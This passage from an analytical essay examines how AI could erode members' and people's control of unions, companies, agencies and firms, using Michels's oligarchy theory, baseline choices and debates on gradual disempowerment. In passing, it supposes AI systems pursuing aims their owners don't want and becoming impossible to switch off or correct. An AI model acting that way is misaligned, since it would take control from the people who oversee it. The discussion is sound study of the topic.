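Ratings of actual influence don't depend so directly on expectations, but people still have to decide what counts as "a lot", and they may answer partly from their general mood. In Gallup's data, 58 per cent of employees with a lot of say over technology were highly satisfied with their jobs, against 24 per cent of those with none. Having a say may make people satisfied, or satisfied people may rate their say more highly. Ratings may also miss influence that employees don't know about, such as when managers drop a proposal because they expect the staff to object. The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, and the British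 researchers interviewed 32 per cent of the people they selected.

There is still a case for these surveys. Díaz-Linhart, Kochan and colleagues (2025) tested a measure of the voice gap on 1,307 American workers in *Does Voice Gap Influence Workers’ Job Attitudes and Well-Being?* MIT Sloan reports that people with a gap were less satisfied, more burned out and more interested in finding another job, even after the researchers allowed for other features of their work. The researchers concluded that the measure was a reliable and valid way to judge job quality. That seems right, but it may still be a poor way to judge who would win a dispute.

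Surveys are most useful for tracking change when researchers return to the same people. Gallup's *The American Job Quality Study* (2026) covered more than 17,000 workers, over 11,000 of whom had also taken part the year before. If some of these repeat participants' employers introduced AI between the surveys and others did not, researchers could compare how the two groups' answers changed. They would still need to check the answers against something better than satisfaction, such as a record of which staff proposals the employer adopted.

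### Five possible baselines

Even with a good measure of influence, a researcher needs a baseline to compare it with. The formal rules are the easiest baseline to find because they are written down. If a union's constitution says that its congress decides policy, members can hold the executive to that rule without proving that anyone ever followed it. But a gap between the rules and practice is a loss only if members once had the control the rules describe. A researcher who looks only for changes in the rules will also miss any control that members lost while the rules stayed the same.

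AI has already produced new rules of this kind. Eurofound's *A new world of work* reports a European survey in which 26 per cent of workers said that a computer program decided some elements of their work. Just over half of them, or 15 per cent of all respondents, said there was a clear procedure for disputing its decisions. The rest lack even a formal remedy. Researchers would still need to find out how many objections succeed where a procedure exists.

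A second possible baseline is the founding period, which Michels used for the workers' movement. This suits members who want to know whether their organization has departed from its original principles. But the founders were usually few and had chosen one another, so their meetings are a demanding standard for an organization that now has 200,000 members. Other organizations began under a dominant founder, which makes the baseline too low. Most of today's members also joined after the founding, so the membership as a body may have lost influence since then without any current member having experienced the loss.

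The level just before AI is more practical because researchers can measure it in organizations that have not yet adopted the technology, without relying on anyone's memory. But control also changes for reasons other than AI. Battilana, Yen and colleagues (2022), in *Democratizing Work*, argue that the priority given to shareholders has eroded workers' power since the 1970s. If they are right and the erosion continues, anyone who compares 2020 with 2030 will wrongly attribute some of it to AI. A court ruling such as *Trump v. Slaughter* can also change who controls an agency while the agency is installing new software.

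The baseline date is also hard to fix. Dutch agencies were letting computers decide student grants in the 1990s, and Australia automated its welfare debt assessments in 2015, years before most people had heard of generative AI. A baseline set after both is reasonable for studying the effect of chatbots, but not for studying the effect of automated decisions.

The counterfactual baseline is the level of control members would have had at the later date without AI. It is the right comparison for measuring what AI caused, because it excludes losses that would have happened anyway. Nobody can observe it, so every estimate depends on assumptions about what would otherwise have happened. It also does not show whether members would have had enough control without AI, and those who would have had almost none can have a serious complaint unrelated to AI.

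That complaint calls for a minimum acceptable level of influence, based on what people are owed rather than what they used to have. Battilana and colleagues cite a manifesto claiming that workers have a "collective right to validate or veto" a firm's decisions. Their main argument is that these decisions shape workers' whole lives, including their health, finances and time with their families. On this view, a company that never gave its workers a say is below the minimum, even though they have lost no influence.

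People who disagree about what workers or members are owed will disagree about the minimum. Gallup partly avoids this problem by letting workers set their own. A job meets its threshold for voice if the worker has as much influence as he thinks he should, or nearly as much. A worker who has no influence and thinks he should have none therefore counts as having enough voice. A fixed minimum shows a loss of control only when an organization falls below it, so it misses even a large loss that leaves members just above the minimum.

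### Shifting baselines

People can also lower their baseline without noticing. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how this happens in *Anecdotes and the Shifting Baseline Syndrome of Fisheries* (1995). Each generation of scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured declines from there. The stocks had shrunk by the time the next generation arrived, so that generation started from a lower baseline. The losses within each career could look moderate while the total loss was enormous.

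Pauly wanted scientists to take old anecdotes seriously. In the 1920s, a colleague's grandfather fished for mackerel in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden, and complained that bluefin tuna, which had no market then, kept getting caught in his nets. Later research supports Pauly's idea. In 2005, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found that old fishers in the Gulf of California named about five times as many depleted species as young ones did.

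The same thing could happen with control. Suppose members win 60 of every 100 disputes when one generation joins, 40 when the next joins and 20 when that generation retires. Each generation sees a loss of only 20, though the total is 40. A voice gap would not show the decline at all if expectations fell as fast as influence. On Gallup's four-point scale, somebody who has "some" influence and wants "a lot" has a gap of one step, and so does a successor who has none and wants "a little".

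But people also remember golden ages that never existed. The Swedish Social Democrats' leaders were already overruling activists on pensions in the 1950s, when party members supposedly had far more control. So memories of lost influence need checking against records such as minutes, strike settlements and old surveys. This makes the two early American surveys valuable, along with the answers researchers collect now. Gallup's first survey came more than two years after the release of ChatGPT, so it is already a little late as a baseline from before AI. People who start work in 2030 may never have known a workplace without AI and may find it hard to say what, if anything, they have lost.

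### One hundred conflicts in a co-operative

An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. In a large worker co-operative, members and managers come into conflict 100 times, and a researcher counts how often the members win. Members can outvote the managers, and because they do most of the work, they can also threaten to stop.

The rules gave members the last word on everything, so by the rules alone they would have won all 100 conflicts. Soon after the founding, they won 60. Just before the managers adopted AI, they won 20, five by voting and 15 because the business depended on their work. Ten years later, they won six, four by voting and two through dependence. Without AI, they would still have dropped to 15, four by voting and 11 through dependence, because the co-operative was hiring more employees who were not members.

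| Baseline | Won by votes | Won through dependence | Total won | Loss with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal rules | not divided | not divided | 100 | 94 |
| Founding period | not divided | not divided | 60 | 54 |
| Just before AI | 5 | 15 | 20 | 14 |
| Ten years later without AI | 4 | 11 | 15 | 9 |

Depending on the baseline, the loss is 94, 54, 14 or nine points, and only the last figure measures the effect of AI. Those nine points are about a tenth of the members' shortfall from the rules, but 60 per cent of the wins that members would have had without AI. Both comparisons are correct, so a manager could quote the tenth to play down the effect, while an angry member could quote the 60 per cent.

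Members win four conflicts by voting with or without AI, but the number they win through dependence falls from 11 to two. A researcher who counted only votes would therefore find no loss. Indexes built from voting rights, contested elections or turnout could likewise stay steady while members lost most of their influence.

In practice the two kinds of win are harder to separate. Managers may honour a vote because they fear a strike if they ignore it. If that explained two of the four wins by voting, members would also lose those two once the business could run without them. They would win only two conflicts by voting and two through dependence, and the loss from AI would be 11 points. A count of votes would show only two of those 11 points.

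If the baseline is a minimum acceptable level, whether AI caused the failure depends on where that level is set. If members ought to win at least ten conflicts, the co-operative would have met the standard without AI, so AI is responsible for the failure. If they ought to win 30, the co-operative was failing before AI arrived. It now falls 24 wins short, and AI accounts for nine of those.

The table also counts every conflict equally. If members save their threats for what matters most to them, the nine lost wins might include a pay cut and a factory closure, while the six they keep concern minor matters such as the canteen. The 60 per cent figure would then greatly understate the loss, though it would overstate it if the lost disputes were trivial. Researchers could ask members to rank the conflicts by importance before they know who won.

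### Estimating what would have happened without AI

In a real co-operative, nobody would know that members would have had 15 wins without AI. The usual way to estimate that figure is to look at how similar organizations that did not adopt AI changed. If members' wins fell from 20 to six where managers adopted AI and from 20 to 15 where they didn't, the estimated effect of AI is a loss of nine wins, the fall of 14 minus the fall of five.

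This works only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without AI. They might not have, because managers may find it easier to introduce AI where members are already losing influence. Some of the extra decline would then have happened anyway, and the estimate would be too high. The estimate could also be too low, because managers in organizations that don't use AI may weaken members by threatening to adopt it. If such threats meant that members there won 12 conflicts instead of 15, the estimate would fall to six points although the true effect was still nine.

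A comparison at a single date is much worse. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 52 per cent of employees who used AI at least weekly had what Gallup classes as quality jobs, compared with 32 per cent of those who never used it. People with better jobs may be more likely to have access to AI, so the gap doesn't show that AI improves jobs.

Researchers would also need many conflicts. With one organization of each kind and 100 independent conflicts in each period, the 95 per cent margin of error on the nine-point estimate would be about 14 points either way, so researchers could not tell whether AI had any effect. With ten organizations of each kind, the margin would shrink to between four and five points. Few organizations have 100 recorded conflicts between members and leaders, so researchers will probably have to pool conflicts from many organizations or accept less direct measures.

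### Two mistakes about the starting point

Members who have little control can still lose most of it to AI. The evidence from parties, companies and agencies mostly shows that members had little control, rather than none. Sceptics sometimes argue that AI cannot take control away from people who have already lost it. That is true of the 85 conflicts the co-operative's members would have lost anyway, but not of the 15 they would still have won.

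AI can even deprive members of control they didn't have when it arrived. Suppose members of a union win no conflicts but are about to force a reform that would let them win 20. If the union's leaders use AI to defeat the reform, members still win none. A before-and-after comparison would therefore miss the counterfactual loss of 20 conflicts.

People who worry about AI can make the opposite mistake and assume that members had plenty of control before AI. A researcher who used the co-operative's founding as the baseline, rather than its condition just before AI, would blame AI for 54 lost wins instead of nine. Kulveit and colleagues' premise that society's main systems are "fairly aligned" with human preferences makes this mistake easier, although it concerns whether people benefit from those systems, not whether they control them.

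The baseline has to be estimated, and estimates from the same data can differ widely. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, examined 1,779 proposed changes in American policy from 1981 to 2002 and concluded that average citizens had little or no independent influence. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien replied in *When Do the Rich Win?* (2017) that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine-tenths of these proposals. On the 185 that divided them, the rich got what they wanted 53 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the middle did. This suggests that the middle class had more influence than Gilens and Page concluded, but it compares two groups of citizens, so it does not show how often citizens prevail over politicians.

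An inflated baseline can also lead people to expect too much from restricting AI. If the co-operative gave up AI and everything else returned to what it would have been, its members would win nine more conflicts out of 100. They would still lose 85, and to win more of those they would need other changes, such as direct elections or a rule that employees can become members.

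## New in kind or only in degree

In the invented co-operative, the members lost nine conflicts out of a hundred because of AI. If the managers won those nine, AI strengthened an existing oligarchy. But the managers might also have come to rely on a system that they didn't understand and couldn't switch off, and Michels described nothing like that. The difference matters when choosing a remedy, because direct elections, independent newspapers and strikes all depend on those in charge being human and needing other people.

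### Three tests

Small changes can add up to a difference in kind when they cross a threshold. An investor who raises her share of a company's votes from 49 to 51 per cent gains only two percentage points, but the other shareholders can no longer outvote her even if they all agree. Three tests check for such thresholds in the control of an organization.

One test is whether any group of people still has final control, meaning that it could change what the organization does or replace whatever runs it. In every oligarchy Michels described, some group had final control, even if only half a dozen men. The test is about what people could do, so a board that has never overruled its chief executive may still have final control.

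Another question is whether the people who lost control could regain it by withdrawing their cooperation. Party members can stop paying dues, clerks can stop processing forms, and soldiers can stay in their barracks. They may fail or never try, but their leaders still risk losing that cooperation.

The remaining test is whether the mechanism works without human agents. The party leaders Michels described controlled the press through editors and the branches through paid secretaries. Any of them could have leaked a document, joined a rival or deliberately done the job badly. A mechanism that runs on software depends on fewer such people, perhaps none.

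The earlier formula for the long-run share of oligarchies, *s* / (*s* + *r*), shows why reversal matters so much. Here *s* is the yearly chance that members lose control and *r* the yearly chance that they recover it. With *s* at 5 per cent, cutting *r* from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the share from 83 to 98 per cent, and the average wait for a recovery from a hundred years to a thousand. If *r* falls to zero, the loss becomes permanent, but the share rises only from 98 to 100 per cent, which a researcher counting oligarchies would hardly notice. For members, though, waiting a thousand years is no better than waiting for ever, so a large enough difference of degree can hurt them as much as a difference in kind.

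### The argument for degree

The argument that AI brings nothing new in kind has three premises. The first is that members had little control before AI. The second is that AI weakens them through causes Michels had already named, mainly the leaders' expertise, their hold on information and the members' need to delegate. The third is that strengthening a cause only increases its effect and doesn't produce a different kind of effect.

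Everyday uses of AI fit this description well. A union treasurer who prepares the budget with AI knows more about the money than the members do, as treasurers always have. A press officer who uses AI to draft forty articles a day instead of two has more influence, but the members were already reading what the leadership wanted them to read.

The political theorist David Runciman argues in *The Handover* (2023) that people gave a good deal of control to artificial decision-makers, in the form of states and corporations, long before anyone built a computer. Thomas Hobbes described the state as an "artificial man" in 1651. A state can owe a debt after everyone who agreed to it has died, and a corporation can pursue a goal that none of its employees cares about. In Runciman's view, these artificial agents have made people richer, safer and healthier, but may yet destroy them.

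Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, made a similar comparison in The Economist in 2023. AI researchers joke that a large language model is a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a friendly mask. Farrell and Shalizi answered that markets, bureaucracies and even electoral democracy are such monsters too, and that people have lived among them for centuries. They developed the idea with the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025). A market price condenses what many buyers and sellers know into one figure, and a government reduces millions of lives to a few categories. They argue that large AI models also condense what people know into a form that others can use, and lose detail in the process.

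This seems right about the experience of dealing with such systems. Whether an application fails because of a form or a model, the applicant has run into a simplified description of themselves that they had no part in writing. But Farrell and Shalizi also wrote that people gain some freedom by setting these systems against one another, such as by using bureaucracies to restrain markets and elections to restrain bureaucrats. That works as long as the systems are separate. If regulators, companies and election campaigns all relied on the same two or three AI models for advice, an error or bias in one model could affect all of them at once, and people would be less able to use one system to restrain another.

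Losing relative power is also nothing new. In a January 2025 comment on the work of Kulveit and colleagues, Matthew Barnett pointed out that groups often lose relative power as economies grow, and that few people think it was bad that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution. But the aristocracy lost that influence to other people, with much of it going to manufacturers and later to their workers. Unless AI also moves control from some people to others, the example doesn't support the view that its effects differ only in degree.

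The premise about members' earlier weakness is the strongest of the three, as long as it claims that they had little control rather than none. The premise about Michels's causes is true but incomplete. Michels explained why members need leaders, but none of his seven steps covers the possibility that AI may let leaders manage without members and most of their staff. The premise that more of the same cause makes only a difference of degree is false as a general rule, since an investor whose share of the votes rises to 51 per cent gains control.

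### The argument for kind

An oligarchy relies on people, both its leaders and those who work for them. According to Kulveit and colleagues, AI removes this reliance, first by replacing the workers and then by replacing the leaders' own judgement.

A critic of their paper objected that bureaucracies and companies had long been taking power away from people, and that people had still benefited from these poorly aligned systems. One of its authors replied that a bureaucracy staffed by people can do only what people can think of and its staff are willing to carry out. These limits are real but often weak. A tax office with human staff could never have read every citizen's letters, even if its director wanted it to, because it would have needed nearly as many readers as there were citizens.

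Competition also limited how far groups could harm their own members. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, though otherwise sceptical of the hypothesis, accepts its claim that cultural ideas that killed people or left them unable to work have tended to die out, because the groups that adopted them lost to other groups. The essay says this constraint disappears once AI makes human labour obsolete. A company or state could then adopt a policy that ruined its own people's health without losing ground to competitors.

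Leaders who no longer need staff are still a recognizable kind of oligarch, and people still have final control. The usual explanation for why leaders would give up their own judgement as well is competition. Suppose two companies start out the same size. In one, the executives study each important decision before they approve it, and the company grows by 5 per cent a year. In the other, the executives let an AI system decide, and the company grows by 8 per cent a year. After twenty years, the second company accounts for 64 per cent of their combined size. The first company's executives still have full control of it, but they control a shrinking part of the economy.

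The result in this example depends on how much careful review slows growth. If review cut growth from 30 to 10 per cent, the company run by AI would account for 97 per cent of the total after the same twenty years. If AI also made human review quicker, the two companies might grow at almost the same rate, and there would be little reason to stop reviewing. Kulveit and his co-authors have not measured how much review slows growth, and the effect probably varies a lot, since a trading firm loses more by waiting an hour than a pension fund does.

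Leaders who stop exercising judgement may lose the ability to exercise it. According to a 2026 paper by Subramanyam Sahoo, as summarized in the forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, people delegate more to AI because it is more efficient than they are, their own abilities decline for lack of use, and resistance becomes harder and eventually impossible. If Sahoo is right, people can lose final control without anybody deciding to give it up. An airline whose pilots had not landed a plane by hand for ten years could still order them to switch off the autopilot, but it would be unwise to do so.

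The critic also made an argument that is harder to answer. On this view, the process ends in disaster only if the AI system pursues something its owners don't want. That would be an ordinary alignment failure, and the long decline of human influence before it would be the circumstances in which it happened, not the cause. The argument is good on harm but weaker on control. If a system serves executives well for the rest of their lives but they can no longer correct it, they have lost control of it and are merely lucky in Barry's sense.

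People who lose control to AI may be better off. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AI that really served human interests might govern better than people do, and compares leaving big decisions to humans with leaving them to a ten-year-old. Children do benefit from parents they cannot control, but they take over their own affairs when they grow up, and people governed by AI would not.

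### Would AI advisers protect people?

Some critics of Kulveit and his co-authors think that people could avoid disempowerment by asking for advice. A shareholder with an honest and capable AI adviser could ask whether a proposed change to the company would reduce her influence, and vote against it if so. She could also let an AI representative attend every meeting, read every document and vote as she would have voted. This representative would have the time and information that Michels thought members lacked.

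AI representatives could greatly help members who have strong formal control. The co-operative's members won only four conflicts by voting. If AI representatives raised that to 20, the members would win 16 more conflicts, which is more than the nine they had lost because of AI.

An adviser is much less useful to people whose influence came from their work. A clerk who asks whether software will soon replace her may get an accurate answer, but the answer gives her nothing to bargain with. It might help if it came early enough for her and her colleagues to negotiate while their employer still needed them.

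The advice could also be worse where it matters most, because a company or government that builds an AI adviser has a reason to restrict it if it expects honest advice to reduce its power. One of the paper's authors imagined an AI that tells a citizen his country is heading toward disempowerment and needs major government reform, but declines to help because its overseers would not allow it. People also often fail to act on good advice. Governments have had detailed scientific reports on climate change since 1990, and emissions have continued to rise.

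Competition is a further problem for AI advisers, although it affects AI representatives less. If a company can simulate a week of meetings in a few seconds, waiting for its shareholders to think about the outcome puts it at a disadvantage. Representatives that vote at the same speed would remove the delay, but shareholders would learn about the decision afterwards, and would need to be able to punish or replace a representative that had voted against their wishes. Michels's members faced the same problem with their delegates, but a shareholder could dismiss an AI representative without persuading thousands of others to join in.

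### Would a few people stay in charge?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* grants that most people may lose their wages and political influence, but doubts that everybody would. If AI systems do all the work and own nothing, all income goes to the owners of the companies and machines. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax away more than half of those wages and give the money to people. The people in charge of the leading states and AI companies probably number in the dozens. They would have honest AI assistants to warn them if the assistants did what they were told, and a group that small could probably reach an agreement. The essay guesses that scenarios in which everyone loses power despite well-behaved AI are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

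The essay presents its estimate as a guess and also makes the best case it can for the opposite view. In that scenario, about twenty AI companies and several rival blocs of countries compete. People gradually come to accept AI systems spending resources on aims of their own, and they prefer products that don't bother them with warnings. Those who insist on honest AI keep their investments but own a smaller share of the economy every year, like the careful executives in the earlier example. Each step is believable, but the scenario requires all of them to happen without any powerful group stopping the process.

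In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Adam Bales finds several ways more powerful AI might disempower people. But he argues that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and that the case for expecting such AI is speculative.

If a few people do stay in charge, the change AI brings is only one of degree by the test of final control. But a union's members can threaten a five-person executive that needs 300 clerks, 2,000 branch officials and the members' dues, and they can't threaten one that needs nobody. By the tests of reversal and human agents, then, extreme concentration of power could be new in kind for the people who are shut out, who nearly always include an organization's members, though not for humanity as a whole.

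There are still reasons to prefer human oligarchs to having no humans in charge. Human oligarchs grow old and quarrel, and rivals can exploit both. They also need food, clean air and a habitable climate, so they are unlikely to choose policies that would destroy these things for everyone. This doesn't give members control, but it limits how badly their leaders can treat them.

### Would people resist?

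In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment leave out conflict. He examines two accounts, one by Kulveit and his co-authors and one by the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects many smaller harms from AI to accumulate until society collapses. In his view, both include feedback that makes the danger worse but none that slows it, and people appear in them as onlookers while society slides towards catastrophe.

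Jedlička expects people displaced by AI to behave differently from the workers who opposed earlier machines. English textile workers, known as Luddites, broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Those displaced by AI will include highly skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over the use of AI. Jedlička imagines a hostile divide between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and wealth depend on the technology, and people who have lost their work or autonomy. He also expects the outcome to differ between countries. The European Union, with its stronger social protection, may absorb job losses more easily than the United States, and the Chinese state can control both the technology and what people say about it.

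Jedlička's main proposal is to separate two events that writers on AI often treat as one. A technological singularity would be a sudden leap in what AI can do. A "social singularity" is a break in the life of a society caused by people expecting such a leap. Depositors who believe that a bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Beliefs can also prevent what they predict, since people who believe that AI is about to take their power may act early enough to stop it.

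This is a serious gap in the gradual scenarios, and timing makes it worse. Workers who wait until their employer no longer needs them have waited too long, so people who see the change coming have a strong reason to fight early. A slow process gives them more time to fight than a sudden takeover would. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* likewise suggests that people could respond to problems as they appear, with a much better understanding than they have now.

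But Jedlička's examples show only that people resist new machines, not that they win. He concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived, and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades. The authorities sent soldiers against both groups, and the soldiers obeyed. Kulveit and his co-authors expect that states with AI-enhanced security forces could contain a revolution, and the leaders of such states would no longer have to worry about soldiers disobeying.

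So resistance affects how likely a difference in kind is much more than what that difference would consist of. Jedlička allows that events may follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupts them. Whether such a revolt can succeed depends on when it comes, because people who rise up while the state still needs police officers and engineers have a chance of winning some of them over.

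### Cheap expertise for members

AI could also weaken what Michels saw as the main cause of oligarchy, members' reliance on their leaders' knowledge. For a few pounds a month, a member can now ask an AI model to explain a balance sheet, compare this year's spending with last year's and draft a motion in the correct form.

If a union of 10,000 members has a serious error in its accounts, and each member has a one in 2,000 chance of reading the accounts and spotting it, about five members will find it on average. The chance that nobody does is below 1 per cent. If AI raises each member's chance to one in 20, about 500 will find it. Somebody was likely to notice the error anyway, so AI barely improves the chance of discovery. The main gain is that many more members know about the error, which matters because an executive can ignore five complaints more easily than 500.

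The 500 members still have to find one another and reach the other 9,500. If the leaders hold the only list of addresses and edit the union's journal, better accountants won't help the members do that. AI can make up for missing expertise and, to some extent, missing time. It does much less to weaken the leaders' control of communication, and it doesn't change rules that give members no vote.

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that large groups cannot deliberate together. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on disputed questions. An AI model turned these into a joint statement and revised it after the participants criticized the draft. The participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. A model can read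 10,000 opinions as easily as five, so the method might eventually let the members of a large union deliberate together, which Michels thought impossible. But the experiment didn't involve leaders who wanted a different result, and whoever runs the model decides which question it puts to the members.

In a British trial from the following year, Lennart Luettgau and colleagues randomly assigned participants to learn about political issues by talking to AI models or by searching the internet. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) reports that both groups came to believe more true statements and fewer false ones, and that they improved by about the same amount. This is reassuring about AI's accuracy, but it also suggests that AI gives members little knowledge that search engines had not already given them, and search engines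 have not ended oligarchy in unions or parties. Facts about political issues are easy to look up, though, and AI could help more with a task such as checking a set of accounts.

Leaders can use AI too, and it is good at persuading people. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with one of 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51 per cent more persuasive, but the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. An executive that gave every member a chatbot to answer questions about union policy could therefore win votes it would otherwise have lost. Members could check its answers with a chatbot of their own, but they would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

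A direct test would be fairly simple to design. A union could give a random half of its branches an independent AI assistant with access to the accounts, the rulebook and the minutes of past congresses. Researchers would count how many motions each group of branches put forward against the executive's wishes and how many passed. They would also need to repeat the test with an assistant configured by the executive. If members did better with the independent assistant than with none, and worse with the executive's than with none, the effect of AI on oligarchy would depend mainly on who controls the assistant.

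### Four organizations

Applied to particular organizations, the three tests often disagree with one another.

| Organization | Do people still have final control? | Could refusal reverse the loss? | Does it need human agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union run by an oligarchy | Yes, the leaders | Yes | Yes |
| Company whose managers replace most staff | Yes, managers and large shareholders | Not by the former staff | Only a few |
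| Agency that automates case decisions | Yes, politicians and senior officials | Hardly ever by claimants | To write rules and maintain software |
| Firm whose executives cannot assess what they approve | On paper | Only if the firm can run without the system | Only to sign |

The oligarchic union is the case Michels had in mind, and giving its leaders AI does not change the answers. They may use it to write the journal, reply to complaints and predict which branches are likely to rebel. This makes the oligarchy stronger, but the members can still stop paying dues or ignore a call to strike, and the leaders still depend on branch officials. The answers would begin to change if software replaced those officials. The union would then lose some of the people most likely to challenge the leaders, because branch officials know the organization from inside and have their own followers.

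When a company's managers replace nine-tenths of the staff, the dismissed employees lose whatever influence their work gave them, and they cannot regain it by striking, because their jobs no longer exist. This is not a loss of member control, since the company's members are its shareholders, who may even gain control. Colonel Stewart at Standard Oil of Indiana and Sam Altman at OpenAI could both turn to employees for support when others tried to remove them. A chief executive with no staff has no such allies, so replacing employees strengthens whoever holds formal control.

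The agency is similar. Its officials write the rules and software applies them to each case, so a minister can change a rule on Monday and have every decision follow it on Tuesday. If citizens control the minister, automation gives them firmer control of the agency, because front-line staff can no longer quietly ignore instructions. The Boston plan to integrate public housing might have worked under such a system. But if citizens don't control the minister, automation removes people who might have softened or exposed a cruel rule. Claimants can rarely force a change by refusing to take part, because an agency that pays benefits saves money when they stay away. They can still use courts and elections, as the Australians with false welfare debts could. The change is one of degree as long as people who answer to voters write the rules and can tell how the software applies them.

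The firm whose executives approve decisions they cannot assess comes closest to a difference in kind. The executives can reject any proposal, but this gives them control only if they know which ones to reject. If five of the system's 100 proposals this year are bad and the executives reject ten at random, they will on average block 0.5 bad proposals and 9.5 good ones, so they would do better to approve everything.

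Executives have always approved some decisions they didn't understand, on the advice of engineers or lawyers. They could get a second opinion from a rival expert, and they knew an engineer might lose her career over a collapsed bridge. An executive who checks one AI system's advice with another may get the same mistake twice if both systems learned from similar data. An AI system also has no career to lose, though its supplier could lose customers if the advice is bad.

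Dahl's test is hard to use here because it requires two sides that want different things. The executives have no view on most proposals, and the system may not want anything. Researchers could instead have independent specialists review a sample of past decisions, with plenty of time, and then ask the executives whether they would have approved each one had they known what the specialists found. If the answer is nearly always yes, the executives have been well served, though they may still have no control. To find out whether they have any, the firm could switch the system off for a month. If the firm survived, the executives would still have final control, however rarely they used it. If the shutdown would bankrupt the firm within a week, or if nobody dared to try it, the executives would have lost a kind of control that even Michels's oligarchs had over their own organizations.
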